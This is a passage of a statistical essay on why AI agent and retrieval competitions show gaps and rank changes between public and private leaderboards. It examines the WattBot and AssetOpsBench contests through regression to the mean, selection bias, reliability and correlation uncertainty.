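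An untuned reference model also helps here. It answers the same questions as the entrants, so subtracting its public-to-private score change from theirs removes any real difference in difficulty between the two sets, along with much of the chance effect of which questions were drawn.

### Regression to the mean

Systems picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to average on a second measurement. A high public score usually reflects both ability and good luck, and the luck does not carry over to the private set. Systems at the bottom have usually had bad luck, so they improve relative to the others.

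To see how large the effect is, let x be the public score, y the private score, s_public and s_private their standard deviations across systems, and r the Pearson correlation between them. The slope of a regression line is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. For the change, y − x, on the public score, this gives:

slope = cov(y − x, x)/s_public² = cov(y, x)/s_public² − 1 = r·(s_private/s_public) − 1

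Since cov(y, x) = r·s_private·s_public, the slope of the change in score (private minus public) against the public score is r·s_private/s_public − 1. If both sets of scores have the same spread, the slope is r − 1, which is negative unless the correlation is perfect. With r = 0.7 the slope is −0.3, so a system 10 points above the public average should fall by 3 points more than the average system, and one 10 points below should fall by 3 points less. The top systems can therefore fall most even if nobody has tuned anything. The slope can be positive if the private scores are much more spread out than the public ones, as they were for the CIFAR-10 classifiers, where the best systems fell least.

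These movements cancel out over all systems, so regression to the mean alone does not make Δ negative. It makes Δ negative only when the analyst averages a group chosen for its high public scores, such as the top ten.

### The WattBot competition

The WattBot 2025 Challenge shows how hard it can be to explain a small gap. Entrants built systems to answer technical questions about AI's energy use from 32 documents, with citations. *KohakuRAG* (Yeh, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system and analyses the results of all 66 teams. Of the 282 test questions, 66% (about 186) counted towards the public score and 34% (about 96) towards the private score.

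Scores fell from public to private for 43 teams (65%) and rose for 22. The mean change was −0.0106 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one point, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Public scores correlated with the change at −0.389, so teams with higher public scores tended to have larger drops.

| Public rank | Teams | Mean change, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | −3.2 |
| 11–20 | 10 | −2.4 |
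| 21–30 | 10 | +0.2 |
| 31–50 | 20 | −1.8 |
| 51–66 | 16 | +1.3 |

Yeh and colleagues say the overall fall is expected because teams tend to choose configurations with high public scores. That is plausible, but a one-point gap is too small to show it. The standard error of the change is about 5 points for a single system with 80% accuracy, and with c = 0.6 it would still be nearly 4 points for the mean change across all 66 teams. The number of teams whose scores fell is also unconvincing. If the scores had moved independently, the probability of 43 or more falls among 65 changes would have been below 1%, but all the teams answered the same questions, so their scores tended to move together.

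Selection could easily account for the whole gap. A Kaggle leaderboard shows each team's best public score. If a typical team had made five equally good attempts with c = 0.6, its best public score would have been about 2 points too high, twice the actual fall.

Regression to the mean also predicts larger falls at the top, although the pattern in the table is not perfectly regular. If the public and private scores had equal spreads, a correlation of −0.389 between public score and change would correspond to an r of about 0.70 between the public and private scores. Noise alone could produce that on tests of this length if the teams were fairly close in ability. Yeh and colleagues mention regression to the mean too, but they explain it partly by saying that lower teams had more room to improve and that top teams were near the performance ceiling. Neither condition is necessary, because lower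 teams were more likely to have had bad luck on the public test and would be expected to gain on the others for that reason alone.

The same caution applies to their comparison of configurations of the winning system. A single run of Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.901 on the public set and 0.839 on the private set, while a vote among seven runs of another model, GPT-oss-120B, scored 0.862 and 0.857. Yeh and colleagues conclude that combining runs generalises more reliably. They may well be right, since combining runs removes some randomness. But the single run also had the higher public score, which luck had probably raised more, and with 96 private questions, the 5.7-point difference between the two falls could be due to chance.

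The analysis does not include an untuned reference or the teams' first submissions. Either would have helped to determine whether the private questions were harder, because the leaderboard scores alone are not enough to tell.

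## What did the AssetOpsBench competition find?

The two tracks of the contest for industrial maintenance agents gave opposite results. In the planning track, scores fell from the public to the private benchmark, but teams kept roughly the same order. In the execution track, the average score stayed about the same, but teams changed order. Other details in the retrospective by Patel and colleagues make both results harder to interpret.

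### How the contest worked

The competition built on the benchmark from *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which has 141 tasks about maintaining cooling equipment, mainly four chillers and two air handling units. To answer a request, a system coordinates four specialised agents. One fetches sensor data, one links types of failure to the sensors that can detect them, one runs forecasting models, and one searches maintenance records, known as work orders.

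The contest ran from September to November 2025 for CODS, an Indian data science conference. It had two tracks:

- In the planning track, entrants rewrote the prompt and code that divide a request into steps and assign each step to an agent. The code that carried out the plan stayed the same for everyone.
- In the execution track, the planning prompt stayed the same and entrants changed how the system carried out the steps, for example by adding retries or a second agent to take over when the first one failed.

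Every entry used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, so differences in score had to come from the entrants' code or from chance.

The public phase had 11 scenarios and the private phase had 11 others. A language model judged whether each entry had completed each task, and the score was the percentage completed, so one scenario was worth 9.09 points. After the public phase, the organisers took each team's best public submission in each track and ran it on the private scenarios.

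Entrants never saw the questions in either phase. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *AssetOpsBench-Live* that the platform also withheld the record of what each agent had done, because industrial data are confidential. Entrants instead received scores and a summary of the kinds of failure. For each numbered question, they could see whether their system had passed on six criteria, including task completion and the absence of invented content. The numbering stayed the same between submissions, so a team could change its code and check whether question 10 now passed. Each team could make up to 50 attempts, and the most active teams completed 31 in a single track. This gave teams ample opportunity to overfit to the 11 questions without seeing them.

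Of 149 registered teams, 24 got a public score above zero, and only 11 had valid scores in both tracks and a place in the final ranking.

### The results

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Mean private score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Mean gap, Δ | −11.30 | −1.40 |
| Mean gap in scenarios | −1.24 | −0.15 |
| Rank correlation, ρ | 0.69 | −0.13 |
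| Distinct public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 | 9 |

Patel and colleagues describe the planning result as "moderate signal but systematic optimism". For execution, they report a p-value of 0.71, so a correlation at least this far from zero would be common if public and private scores were unrelated. They conclude that the public scores "carry no signal about hidden performance" and that without the private phase the execution ranking would have been no better than a random order.

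The gaps are based on little data. The 13 execution entries passed 78 of 143 attempts at public scenarios and 76 of 143 at private ones, so the whole execution gap is two passes. The planning gap is larger, at roughly 25 passes. The 20 planning entries passed about 119 of 220 public attempts and 94 of 220 private ones.

The small execution gap hides large movements in both directions. The paper gives both scores for ten entries, five in each track:

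| Track | Entry | Public | Private | Change in scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | jainrishi601 | 72.73 | 63.64 | −1 |
| Planning | abc111 | 72.73 | 54.55 | −2 |
| Planning | WaterLevel | 72.73 | 54.55 | −2 |
| Planning | BlueCube | 72.73 | 54.55 | −2 |
| Planning | Smart Maintenance Crew | 71.43 | 45.45 | about −3 |
| Execution | Smart Maintenance Crew | 72.73 | 45.45 | −3 |
| Execution | WaterLevel | 63.64 | 54.55 | −1 |
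| Execution | horizon | 63.64 | 63.64 | 0 |
| Execution | BlueCube | 45.45 | 63.64 | +2 |
| Execution | Entropians | 45.45 | 63.64 | +2 |

(The 71.43 is odd, because no whole number of passes out of 11 gives that percentage. It equals five out of seven, so the platform may not have scored every scenario in that run.)

Smart Maintenance Crew, the public leader in execution, lost three scenarios, while BlueCube and Entropians each gained two and overtook it. Patel and colleagues attribute BlueCube's rise to its design, in which a second agent takes over if the first fails. They suggest that this helps more on varied questions than on the public ones. The explanation is reasonable, but it is based on one entry and two scenarios.

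### The two sets of questions

The paper's appendix lists all 22 questions, which the organisers wrote in pairs, with each private question a variation on a public one. Nine of the pairs concern particular equipment. In eight of these, both questions are about the same machine, and the ninth moves from Chiller 6 to Chiller 3. The questions therefore do not fit the main text's description of the private scenarios as novel and drawn from unseen asset classes. If they did, the low execution correlation might only show that skill with one kind of machine does not transfer to another.

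The next table lists the pairs, with the share of runs that completed each task. The public figures come from about 243 runs per question and the private ones from 35. Both sets of figures combine runs from the two tracks.

| Type | Public question | Passed | Private question | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Metadata for Chiller 6 | 81% | Metadata for Chiller 3 | 86% |
| Sensor data | One Chiller 6 reading for a week | 23% | All Chiller 6 readings for a week | 74% |
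| Failures | Chiller 6 failures that available sensors can detect | 45% | The same, for temperature sensors | 66% |
| Failures | Chiller 6 failures that supply temperature can reveal | 71% | The same, for temperature and power sensors | 77% |
| Forecasting | Whether any forecasting models are supported | 79% | Which types of time series analysis are supported | 0% |
| Forecasting | Whether the TTM model is supported | 81% | Whether the LSTM model is supported | 74% |
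| Work orders | One machine's work orders for 2017 | 1% | Its corrective work orders for 2017 | 0% |
| Work orders | Summary of one machine's events in June 2020 | 0% | The same, for the first week of June | 0% |
| Work orders | Grouping repairs from 2017 to 2019 | 0% | Grouping repairs from 2017 | 0% |
| Multi-agent | Chiller 6 failures that its efficiency can reveal | 55% | The same, for temperature sensors | 66% |
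| Multi-agent | Chiller 6 failures that available sensors can detect | 40% | The same, for temperature and power sensors | 74% |

The private runs came from the teams' best entries, whereas the public runs also included early and weak attempts. The higher private percentages therefore do not show that the private questions were easier.

Three of the 11 public questions, all about work orders, were almost impossible, with only two successes in more than 700 runs. An entry that completed the other eight scored 72.73%, the highest score on the public planning leaderboard. Patel and colleagues call this saturation, and note that one entry with a prompt 12 times as long as the starter version scored no higher than the starter. The work-order questions seem to have caused this limit. The choice of model probably contributed, because Patel and colleagues had found that a Llama-3-70B model completed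 only 7 of 36 work-order tasks in the original benchmark.

Every entry failed four of the 11 questions in the private set. Three were again about work orders, and the fourth was about which types of time series analysis the system supported. The highest score anyone could realistically reach was therefore 7 out of 11, or 63.64%. A team with the top public score would score at least 9.09 percentage points lower on the private set, however well its system generalised.

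Patel and colleagues interpret the failures on the time series question as the system declining to act. All 35 runs scored zero on every criterion, including clarity, and none contained invented content. A fault in running or marking the question could have produced the same pattern. Either way, the question may account for much of the 11.3-point planning gap. Its public counterpart had a pass rate of 79%, and a drop from that to zero on one question in 11 lowers the average score by 7.2 points, nearly two-thirds of the gap.

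Patel and colleagues argue that the two phases were comparable because agents used similar amounts of text and time in both. But resource use is a poor measure of difficulty here, since the time series question that nobody answered took the fewest resources to run of all 22.

Both tracks appear to have used the same questions, so harder questions cannot be the whole explanation. Execution entries also lost the time series question, but their average fell by only 1.4 points. They must have made up most of the loss on other questions, which planning entries did not do.

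### The starter template

BlueCube's planning entry is the closest thing to an untuned reference in this contest, because Patel and colleagues describe it as equivalent to the starter template the organisers gave everyone. Its score fell from 72.73 to 54.55, a loss of two scenarios.

If the entry was the unmodified template, prompt tuning cannot explain that fall. The lower private ceiling accounts for one of the two lost scenarios, and the other could be due to chance or a harder question. Subtracting the template's change from the average planning change gives −11.30 − (−18.18) = +6.88 points. On this measure, the entrants as a group lost fewer points than an untuned system, which is the opposite of what tuning to the public questions would produce.

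That calculation relies on one entry, which is a weak reference. Patel and colleagues label it a "template proxy" because they could not inspect its source code and used the public template instead, but BlueCube may have changed the template. The organisers also chose the entry because it was the team's best public submission, so luck probably raised its public score. A run with the average pass rate on each question would answer all eight solvable public questions less than 1% of the time if the results were independent.

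There is firmer evidence that the template could reach the top public score with little modification. Patel and colleagues did inspect the code of another entry, radhesham_95, and found only cosmetic changes to the template. Its public score was also 72.73, but they report no private score for it.

The template's fall also weakens some of the paper's conclusions about strategy. Patel and colleagues suggest that repeatedly reviewing and rewriting a plan overfits to the public questions, because abc111 used this method and lost 18.18 points. But the template proxy lost the same amount without any reviewing. They also credit worked examples in the prompt for jainrishi601's smaller loss of 9.09 points. But that entry reached the practical ceiling in both phases, so its fall was the smallest possible from its public score. WaterLevel's planning entry also used worked examples and lost twice as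 much.

### Choosing each team's best submission

The organisers compared each team's highest public score with a single private run, so selection bias probably explains part of the planning gap. Given the public pass rates, chance alone could give a run's score a standard deviation of up to about 11.5 points. With that much noise, the highest score from three independent, equally good runs would overstate their true performance by about 10 points on average. The overstatement would be smaller if a team's attempts were similar to each other and larger if the team made more than three, as many did.

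Selection may also help explain why planning scores fell further than execution scores. Teams generally submitted more planning entries, and their planning scores varied more. The middle half of a team's planning scores spanned up to 27 points for some of the most active teams, while the same range for execution was less than 10 points for most teams.

The timing of the best scores is only limited evidence of long-term tuning. Most teams reached their best public score within their first five completed submissions. WaterLevel, an exception, was still improving after 20 submissions and reached 72.73 in planning only in the last days. It then lost two scenarios on the private benchmark, the same number as the template proxy.

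Elsewhere in the appendix, Patel and colleagues argue that the systems had not overfitted to the public questions, because average task completion was 43.3% across the public runs and 47.0% across the private runs. This rise can coexist with the 11-point fall in the main text because the two comparisons use different groups. The 43.3% includes every kind of public attempt, while the 47.0% comes almost entirely from the teams' best entries.

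Comparing the same entries in both phases reverses the result. The 33 entries that the organisers re-scored passed about 54% of the public scenarios and 47% of the private ones. This comparison is also biased, because the organisers chose those entries for their high public scores. A fair test would need to run each chosen entry on the public scenarios again after the selection and compare that new score with its private score.

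### How many teams do the correlations cover?

The paper gives two different correlations for planning. The main text has ρ = 0.69 for 20 teams, while the appendix has ρ = 0.62 (p = 0.04) and does not state the number of teams. The execution correlation is ρ = −0.13 (p = 0.71) in both places, for 13 teams according to the main text.

The p-values allow a check, because they depend only on ρ and the number of teams, n. The usual test converts ρ into

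t = ρ√[(n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)]

and compares it with a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For the appendix's planning correlation of 0.62, this gives p = 0.04 with 11 teams but about 0.004 with 20. For the execution correlation, 11 teams give a p-value between 0.69 and 0.71, allowing for rounding in ρ, and 13 teams give between 0.66 and 0.68. Both printed p-values therefore fit 11 teams better than the 20 and 13 in the main text.

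The final ranking also has 11 teams, so the appendix probably analysed only those teams. Its largest changes in rank, 6 places in planning and 8 in execution, are smaller than the 8 and 9 in the main text, as expected for a smaller group. The execution correlation is −0.13 in both places, however, so either the two groups happened to have the same correlation or the main text gives the result for 11 teams as if it were for 13.

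The error barely affects the execution result, since neither a p-value of 0.67 nor one of 0.71 is evidence of a relation. In planning, the evidence for a positive relation is stronger than the appendix suggests. If the correlation of 0.69 is correct for all 20 teams, its p-value is below 0.001.

A month later, the lead author and a larger group were more cautious about the execution result. Their paper, *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, proposes judging systems by how well their rankings carry over to new tasks. It calls the execution result "suggestive only" because so few teams took part, and treats the planning result as stronger evidence. It still cites the −0.13 correlation as partial support for its claim that agent rankings are unstable.

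### The official ranking

The private phase had less influence on the prizes than its role in the analysis might suggest. Each team's score in a track was

0.6 × public score + 0.3 × private score + 0.1 × t-match,

where t-match was a measure of semantic similarity. The final score gave planning a weight of 0.4 and execution 0.6. Because the public score counted twice as much as the private one, a team could win largely on results that the organisers' own analysis found unreliable.

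Smart Maintenance Crew won with 57.00 points, just ahead of WaterLevel's 56.78, even though its score fell to 45.45 on the private scenarios in both tracks. If only private scores had counted, with the same track weights, it would have had 45.5 points, behind WaterLevel with 54.5 and BlueCube with 60.0.

BlueCube officially finished fourth, 0.001 points behind LostSouls. The official contest page, IKDD's *CODS 2025 Agentic AI Challenge*, lists prizes of ₹50,000 for the winner and ₹25,000 for each of two runners-up, so third place was the last with a prize. The public and private scores alone would have tied the two teams at 51.82, but the t-match term separated them. The organisers had mistakenly left that term on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100. Patel and colleagues calculate that putting it on the same scale would have swapped third and fourth place, as well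 as first and second.

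## Can noise alone produce a correlation near zero?

Noise alone can produce a correlation near zero if the comparison covers only a few systems or each system answers only a few questions. The execution track had both problems, with 13 teams and 11 questions in each set.

When few systems take part, ρ depends heavily on which teams happened to enter. Having few questions weakens the correlation however many systems there are, because luck moves each system up or down the ranking. A contest with 1,000 teams and 11 questions would give a precise value of ρ, but that value would understate how well the teams' abilities on the two sets agreed.

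### Few systems

The usual way to express the uncertainty from a small number of systems is a confidence interval based on the Fisher transformation. This stretches the scale of correlations near −1 and 1 so that the sampling error is about the same everywhere. For n systems, the 95% interval takes three steps:

1. Convert ρ to z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)].
2. Add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3).
3. Convert each limit back with ρ = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1).

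For the execution track, ρ = −0.13 gives z = −0.131, and with 13 teams the margin is 1.96/√10 = 0.620. The limits for z, −0.751 and 0.489, convert back to correlations of −0.64 and 0.45. For the planning track, with ρ = 0.69 and 20 teams, the interval is about 0.35 to 0.87. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports the same intervals. If the execution correlation covers only 11 teams, as its p-value suggests, its interval widens to between −0.68 and 0.51.

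Fisher developed this method for Pearson's r, and ρ varies slightly more from sample to sample. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* describes an adjustment that replaces 1/(n − 3) with (1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3). This change barely affects the execution interval but widens the planning interval to 0.31–0.88.

The method also assumes that the systems are independent. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models from the same family tend to get similar scores, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole families instead of single models. The 13 execution entries may have needed similar treatment. Patel and colleagues found that the code submitted to that track fell into three tight clusters, and 13 entries built on three basic designs contain less information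 than 13 unrelated systems.

A small contest can easily miss a real correlation. With 13 systems, ρ has to be above 0.55 or below −0.55 to reach the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05. A true correlation of 0.5 will therefore go undetected more often than not. The chance of detecting a correlation that really exists is called the power of the test. The number of systems needed for 80% power is approximately

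n = [(1.96 + 0.84)/z]² + 3,

where z is the Fisher transformation of the true correlation.

| True correlation | Chance that 13 systems detect it | Systems needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 194 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29 |
| 0.7 | 78% | 14 |

The same limits apply in other fields. *Unbiased distance correlation with sample-size-aware confidence bounds for comparative omics network analysis* gives the same sample size, 194, for a correlation of 0.2. In brain imaging, *Measurement of Functional Brain Network Connectivity in People with Orthostatic Tremor* includes a calculation that a sample of 13 was enough to detect a correlation of 0.69 with 80% power.

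### Why p = 0.71 does not prove a correlation of zero

A p-value of 0.71 means that the execution data fit a true correlation of zero well, but they also fit other values. On Fisher's scale, −0.26 is as far from the observed −0.13 as zero is, so a true correlation of −0.26 fits equally well. If the true correlation were 0.2, a result at least as far from 0.2 as −0.13 is would occur about 29% of the time.

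The execution result still makes a true correlation of 0.5 implausible, since that would produce a ρ of −0.13 or lower only about 2% of the time. This is compatible with the low power in the table. Power is the probability, before seeing the scores, that a contest of 13 teams would detect a given true correlation, whereas the confidence interval shows which values remain plausible afterwards.

An analyst needs an equivalence test to show that a correlation is negligible. The analyst chooses a range of correlations too small to matter, such as −0.2 to 0.2, and tests whether the true value lies inside it. A common version checks whether the 90% confidence interval fits within the range. Shieh (2021), in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, shows that for a range of ±0.3 this version cannot establish equivalence with fewer than 32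 pairs of scores, even if the observed correlation is zero.

Shieh proposes a more powerful test, but it also needs large samples. If the true correlation is zero, the test needs about 90 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the correlation lies within ±0.3, about 210 for ±0.2 and about 850 for ±0.1. With 25 pairs and a range of ±0.2, that chance is only about 8%, barely above the test's 5% error rate.

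*Links between problem gambling and spending on booster packs* had enough data to show that a rank correlation was close to zero. It compared gambling problems with spending on packs of collectible cards in shops, and the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.003 to 0.155, inside the chosen range of ±0.2. By Fisher's formula, an interval that narrow requires about 600 pairs, and few leaderboards have that many independent systems.

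### Few questions

To see what short tests do to a correlation, write a system's public score as x = t + e. Here t is its true score, meaning the score it would get on an unlimited supply of public-type questions, and e is luck. If luck is unrelated to ability, the variances across systems add up, so var(x) = var(t) + var(e). Reliability is the share of the total that comes from true differences:

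R_public = var(t)/[var(t) + var(e)]

Similarly, the private score is y = u + f, with its own reliability, R_private. If luck on one set is unrelated to luck on the other, it adds nothing to the covariance, so cov(x, y) = cov(t, u). It does add to the standard deviations, s_x and s_y, by which the covariance is divided to get a correlation:

corr(x, y) = cov(t, u)/(s_x·s_y) = corr(t, u) × √(R_public × R_private)

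The observed correlation is therefore the true correlation multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, an effect called attenuation. This relationship is exact for Pearson's r over a large number of systems and approximate for ρ.

The expected attenuation depends on the length of the tests and how much the systems differ. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and the average pass rate is 55%, close to the average in the execution track. If each question were an independent trial with that pass rate, chance would add an error with a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45/n) to a score on a test of n questions. In the table, the public and private sets have the same length.

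| Questions in each set | Standard deviation of luck, points | Reliability | Expected correlation if the true one is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 15.0 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

With 11 questions, the standard deviation of scores due to luck is almost twice that of the true differences between systems. Even if the systems' true public and private scores were perfectly correlated, the expected observed correlation would be 0.22. Detecting a correlation that weak with 80% power would take nearly 160 systems. With 13 systems, the observed correlation would be negative about a quarter of the time, and −0.13 or lower about 13% of the time.

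*Beyond Static Leaderboards* uses a threshold of ρ = 0.85 for a stable ranking. With a true spread of 8 points, each set would need about 220 questions for the expected ρ to reach 0.85, even if the ranking carried over perfectly. A threshold for short tests therefore needs to account for their reliability.

Ndzomga tested how closely rankings from random subsets of tasks match the full rankings on real agent benchmarks. On SciCode, which has 65 scientific programming tasks, subsets of 4 tasks had an average ρ of 0.36 with the full ranking and a minimum of −0.19. On CoreBench Hard, which has 45 tasks about reproducing published research, subsets of 14 had an average of 0.78 and a minimum of 0.59. Two separate sets of 14 tasks would probably agree less, because each of these subsets was part of the benchmark it was compared with.

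The CoreBench result is much better than we would expect from the table for a test of that length. The overlap explains some of this, but the agents also used many different language models, so their abilities probably differed by much more than 8 points. Reliability depends on the systems as well as the test, so the same 14 tasks could rank agents of similar ability badly.

### Questions of unequal difficulty

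The noise figures in the table are too high for most real tests because they treat every question as equally difficult. If every system always passed the easy half of the questions and always failed the hard half, all the systems would score exactly 50%, but the formula would still give a standard deviation of 15 points for 11 questions.

When all systems answer the same questions, a hard question lowers all their scores without changing their order. *AI Cartography* (2026) therefore counts as error only what can change the ranking. This includes random variation and interactions, which occur when a set of questions suits some systems better than others.

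If question i has a pass rate of pᵢ, a better estimate of the variance due to luck is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n². With the per-question pass rates that Patel and colleagues report, the standard deviation due to luck falls from about 15 points to 11.5 for the public set and 10.5 for the private set. For a true spread of 8 points, the reliabilities rise to 0.33 and 0.37, and the expected correlation between observed scores would be 0.35 if the true scores were perfectly correlated.

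On these figures, 13 teams with perfectly correlated true scores would get a ρ of −0.13 or lower about 6% of the time. If the true correlation were 0.5, this would happen about 17% of the time. Noise could therefore have produced the execution result, although this would be somewhat unlikely if the true correlation were strong.

### Estimating reliability from the scores

The true spread of 8 points is an assumption, but an analyst with results for each question can estimate reliability directly. The usual method is to split the questions at random into two halves, score every system on each half, and calculate the correlation r between the two sets of scores. Each half is only half as long as the full test, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for length:

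reliability of the full test = 2r/(1 + r)

For example, a correlation of 0.5 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.67. A single split can give a high correlation by chance, so averaging over many is better. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used 1,000 splits of its survey respondents and notes that the formula is only approximate for rank correlations.

Published tests can be very unreliable for ranking. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied the method to tests of social bias in ten leading language models. The two best tests had reliabilities of 0.57 and 0.56, several were close to zero, and some were negative. In one case, the halves had a correlation of −0.49, for which the formula gave a meaningless reliability of −1.89. Many of these tests could still detect that the models were biased on average. A noisy test can measure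 a group's average well enough but fail to rank its members, so the mean gap Δ can be informative even when ρ is not.

When only one of two measures is noisy, their expected correlation is at most the square root of the noisy measure's reliability. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) estimated a reliability of 0.093 for human ratings averaged by occupation. Even a measure with no error would therefore have an expected correlation of at most √0.093 ≈ 0.30 with those ratings.

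Reversing the attenuation formula, by dividing the observed correlation by √(R_public × R_private), is risky when the reliabilities are low, because a small error in the denominator has a large effect on the result. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied this correction to two measures used to study training images in a 100-class dataset. In 70 of the classes, the corrected correlation fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1.

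The planning track also gives an impossible result. Dividing its ρ of 0.69 by 0.35 gives about 2, so a true spread of 8 points is probably too small for those teams. An expected correlation of 0.69 would need a true spread of at least 16 points. The planning entries apparently differed more, perhaps because a few were very weak, so the same 22 questions could rank them reasonably well. Test length therefore cannot fully explain the low execution correlation. The execution teams must also have been closer in ability, had a lower true correlation, or been unluckier.

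### Ties, saturation and range restriction

Ties occur partly because a test has few questions. Suppose six systems would score 74, 71, 68, 66, 63 and 60 percent on a very long test, and that each gets the nearest possible score on an 11-question test. The first two get 72.73 percent and the other four get 63.64 percent. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.83, although no system has had good or bad luck.

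Ties limit ρ less when the systems are spread over more scores. If the 13 execution teams were divided fairly evenly among their five public scores, ties in those scores would limit ρ to about 0.98, so they could hardly have turned a strong correlation into one near zero.

Saturation, when most systems score close to the maximum or minimum, can lower the correlation. With 100 questions in each set, an average score of 55% and a true spread of 8 points give a reliability of 0.72. If all the systems improve until they average 97%, with a true spread of 1 point, the standard deviation of luck falls from 5 points to 1.7, but the true differences shrink even more, so reliability drops to 0.26. The expected correlation between public and private scores is then also 0.26, even if the true scores are perfectly correlated.

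Questions that are too hard cause the same problem, because a question that every agent fails cannot separate the agents. When Ndzomga selected only the hardest tasks, the average ρ with the full ranking was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for random subsets of the same size. In the AssetOpsBench contest, every private run failed four of the 11 questions, so only seven could affect the order. Three of the five execution entries with published private scores passed all seven.

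Range restriction occurs when the comparison covers only systems of similar ability. For example, eight systems might have these ranks:

| System | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Private rank | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Across all eight, ρ is 0.76, because the same four have the highest scores on both the public and private benchmarks. Among A, B, C and D, ρ is exactly 0. Someone who saw only those four would conclude that public rank was useless, although it perfectly separates them from the other four.

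Halving the spread of true scores from 8 points to 4 also lowers the reliability of a 100-question test, from 0.72 to 0.39. The execution track restricted the range by design, since every team used the same language model and planning prompt. Selecting each team's best public run probably narrowed the range of public scores further.

### When a correlation of zero means no information

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found correlations near zero that noise cannot explain. It measured how much adding irrelevant text to a question changed a model's chance of answering correctly, using 20 trials with the text and 20 without. The correlations between models were close to zero, so when the text disturbed one model on a question, it was not especially likely to disturb another on the same question. But each model's own results were repeatable. On MMLU-Pro, noise would have multiplied a true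 correlation by at least 0.75, so a true value of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more.

A claim that public scores carry no information about private performance also needs a narrow confidence interval for ρ, close to zero. The execution interval of −0.64 to 0.45 includes values that would make the public ranking moderately useful and others that would make it misleading.

The private test also has to be reliable, or no public score could predict it. In the survey study, a language model's predictions of the questions that most divided people by ideology correlated at 0.47 with the answers from a random half of the respondents. The two halves correlated at only 0.35 with each other, so the low figures came largely from noise in the answers being predicted.

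Noise in the public test, unlike noise in the private test, makes public scores less informative. Suppose both tests have a reliability of 0.22 and the true scores are perfectly correlated. The public scores would have an expected correlation of 0.22 with the private scores, but √0.22 ≈ 0.47 with the teams' true private ability. The 0.22 understates how useful the public scores are because noise in the private test also lowers it, while the 0.47 still reflects the information lost by having only 11 public questions.

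No one has published an estimate of private reliability for the execution track. Patel and colleagues released the scoring traces, which should make a split-half estimate possible, but that estimate would probably be low because there were only seven questions that any team could pass.

Finally, the systems have to differ in ability. If they are all equally good, nothing, including their public scores, can predict which will do better on the private test. The five published private scores in the execution track have a standard deviation of 8 points, less than the 10.5 expected from luck alone. Five scores are too few to show that the teams were equally good, but they provide no evidence that the private test detected a difference in ability.

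The execution track results therefore provide no evidence that a team's public rank predicted its private rank, but they do not show that public scores were uninformative. They make a correlation above about 0.5 between the two sets of scores unlikely. A weak or moderate correlation remains possible, and the relation between the teams' underlying abilities could be stronger than the correlation between their scores.

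## Does a low correlation prove overfitting, and does a high one rule it out?

Roelofs and colleagues had the public and private scores of every submission when they looked for overfitting on Kaggle, but they chose not to measure how much the order changed. Their reason was that many entrants have nearly the same accuracy, so small chance differences between the two parts of the test set can reorder the leaderboard even if nobody has overfitted. The researchers call such cases "false positives".

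Even with large test sets, the correlation can be low without overfitting if the entrants are closely matched. Suppose 1,000 entrants have true accuracies close to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the public and private sets have 10,000 items each. Luck adds an error of about 0.3 points to each score, three times the true spread. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation is only 0.1, and a typical entrant moves about 390 places. Yet the typical change in score is 0.4 points, and Δ is close to zero. To raise the expected correlation to 0.85, the organisers would need about 510,000 items in each set.

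### Comparing scores instead of ranks

Roelofs and colleagues studied classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions, and kept only those scored by a metric that at least ten competitions shared. This left 120 competitions, of which 34 used plain accuracy. They looked for overfitting in three increasingly strict ways:

1. They plotted the private score of every submission against its public score. On a large test without overfitting, the points lie close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. Widespread overfitting would pull the later points below it.
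2. They drew the same plot for the top 10% of submissions by public score, because these had probably adapted most to the public items.
3. They compared each submission's gap with a null model, which gives the gaps to expect from chance alone.

The null model fixes the submission's total number of errors across both parts and divides the items at random into two parts of the original sizes. It gives the probability that a random split produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. The standard deviation of the gap over these splits is the standard error of Δ given earlier for a single system (J = 1).

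The calculation needs only the two accuracies and the two test sizes, so it also works for the AssetOpsBench contest. Smart Maintenance Crew's entry had the largest fall among the published execution scores, completing 8 of 11 public scenarios and 5 of 11 private ones. Randomly splitting those 22 results, 13 of them passes, into two groups of 11 would produce a gap of three or more passes about 39% of the time, so the fall is not evidence of overfitting.

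On Kaggle, plots of public against private scores showed a trend close to the diagonal for 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. The exception had a split that was not random. The largest competition, on predicting voting outcomes, had 35,247 submissions, and even the top 10% of them stayed close to the diagonal.

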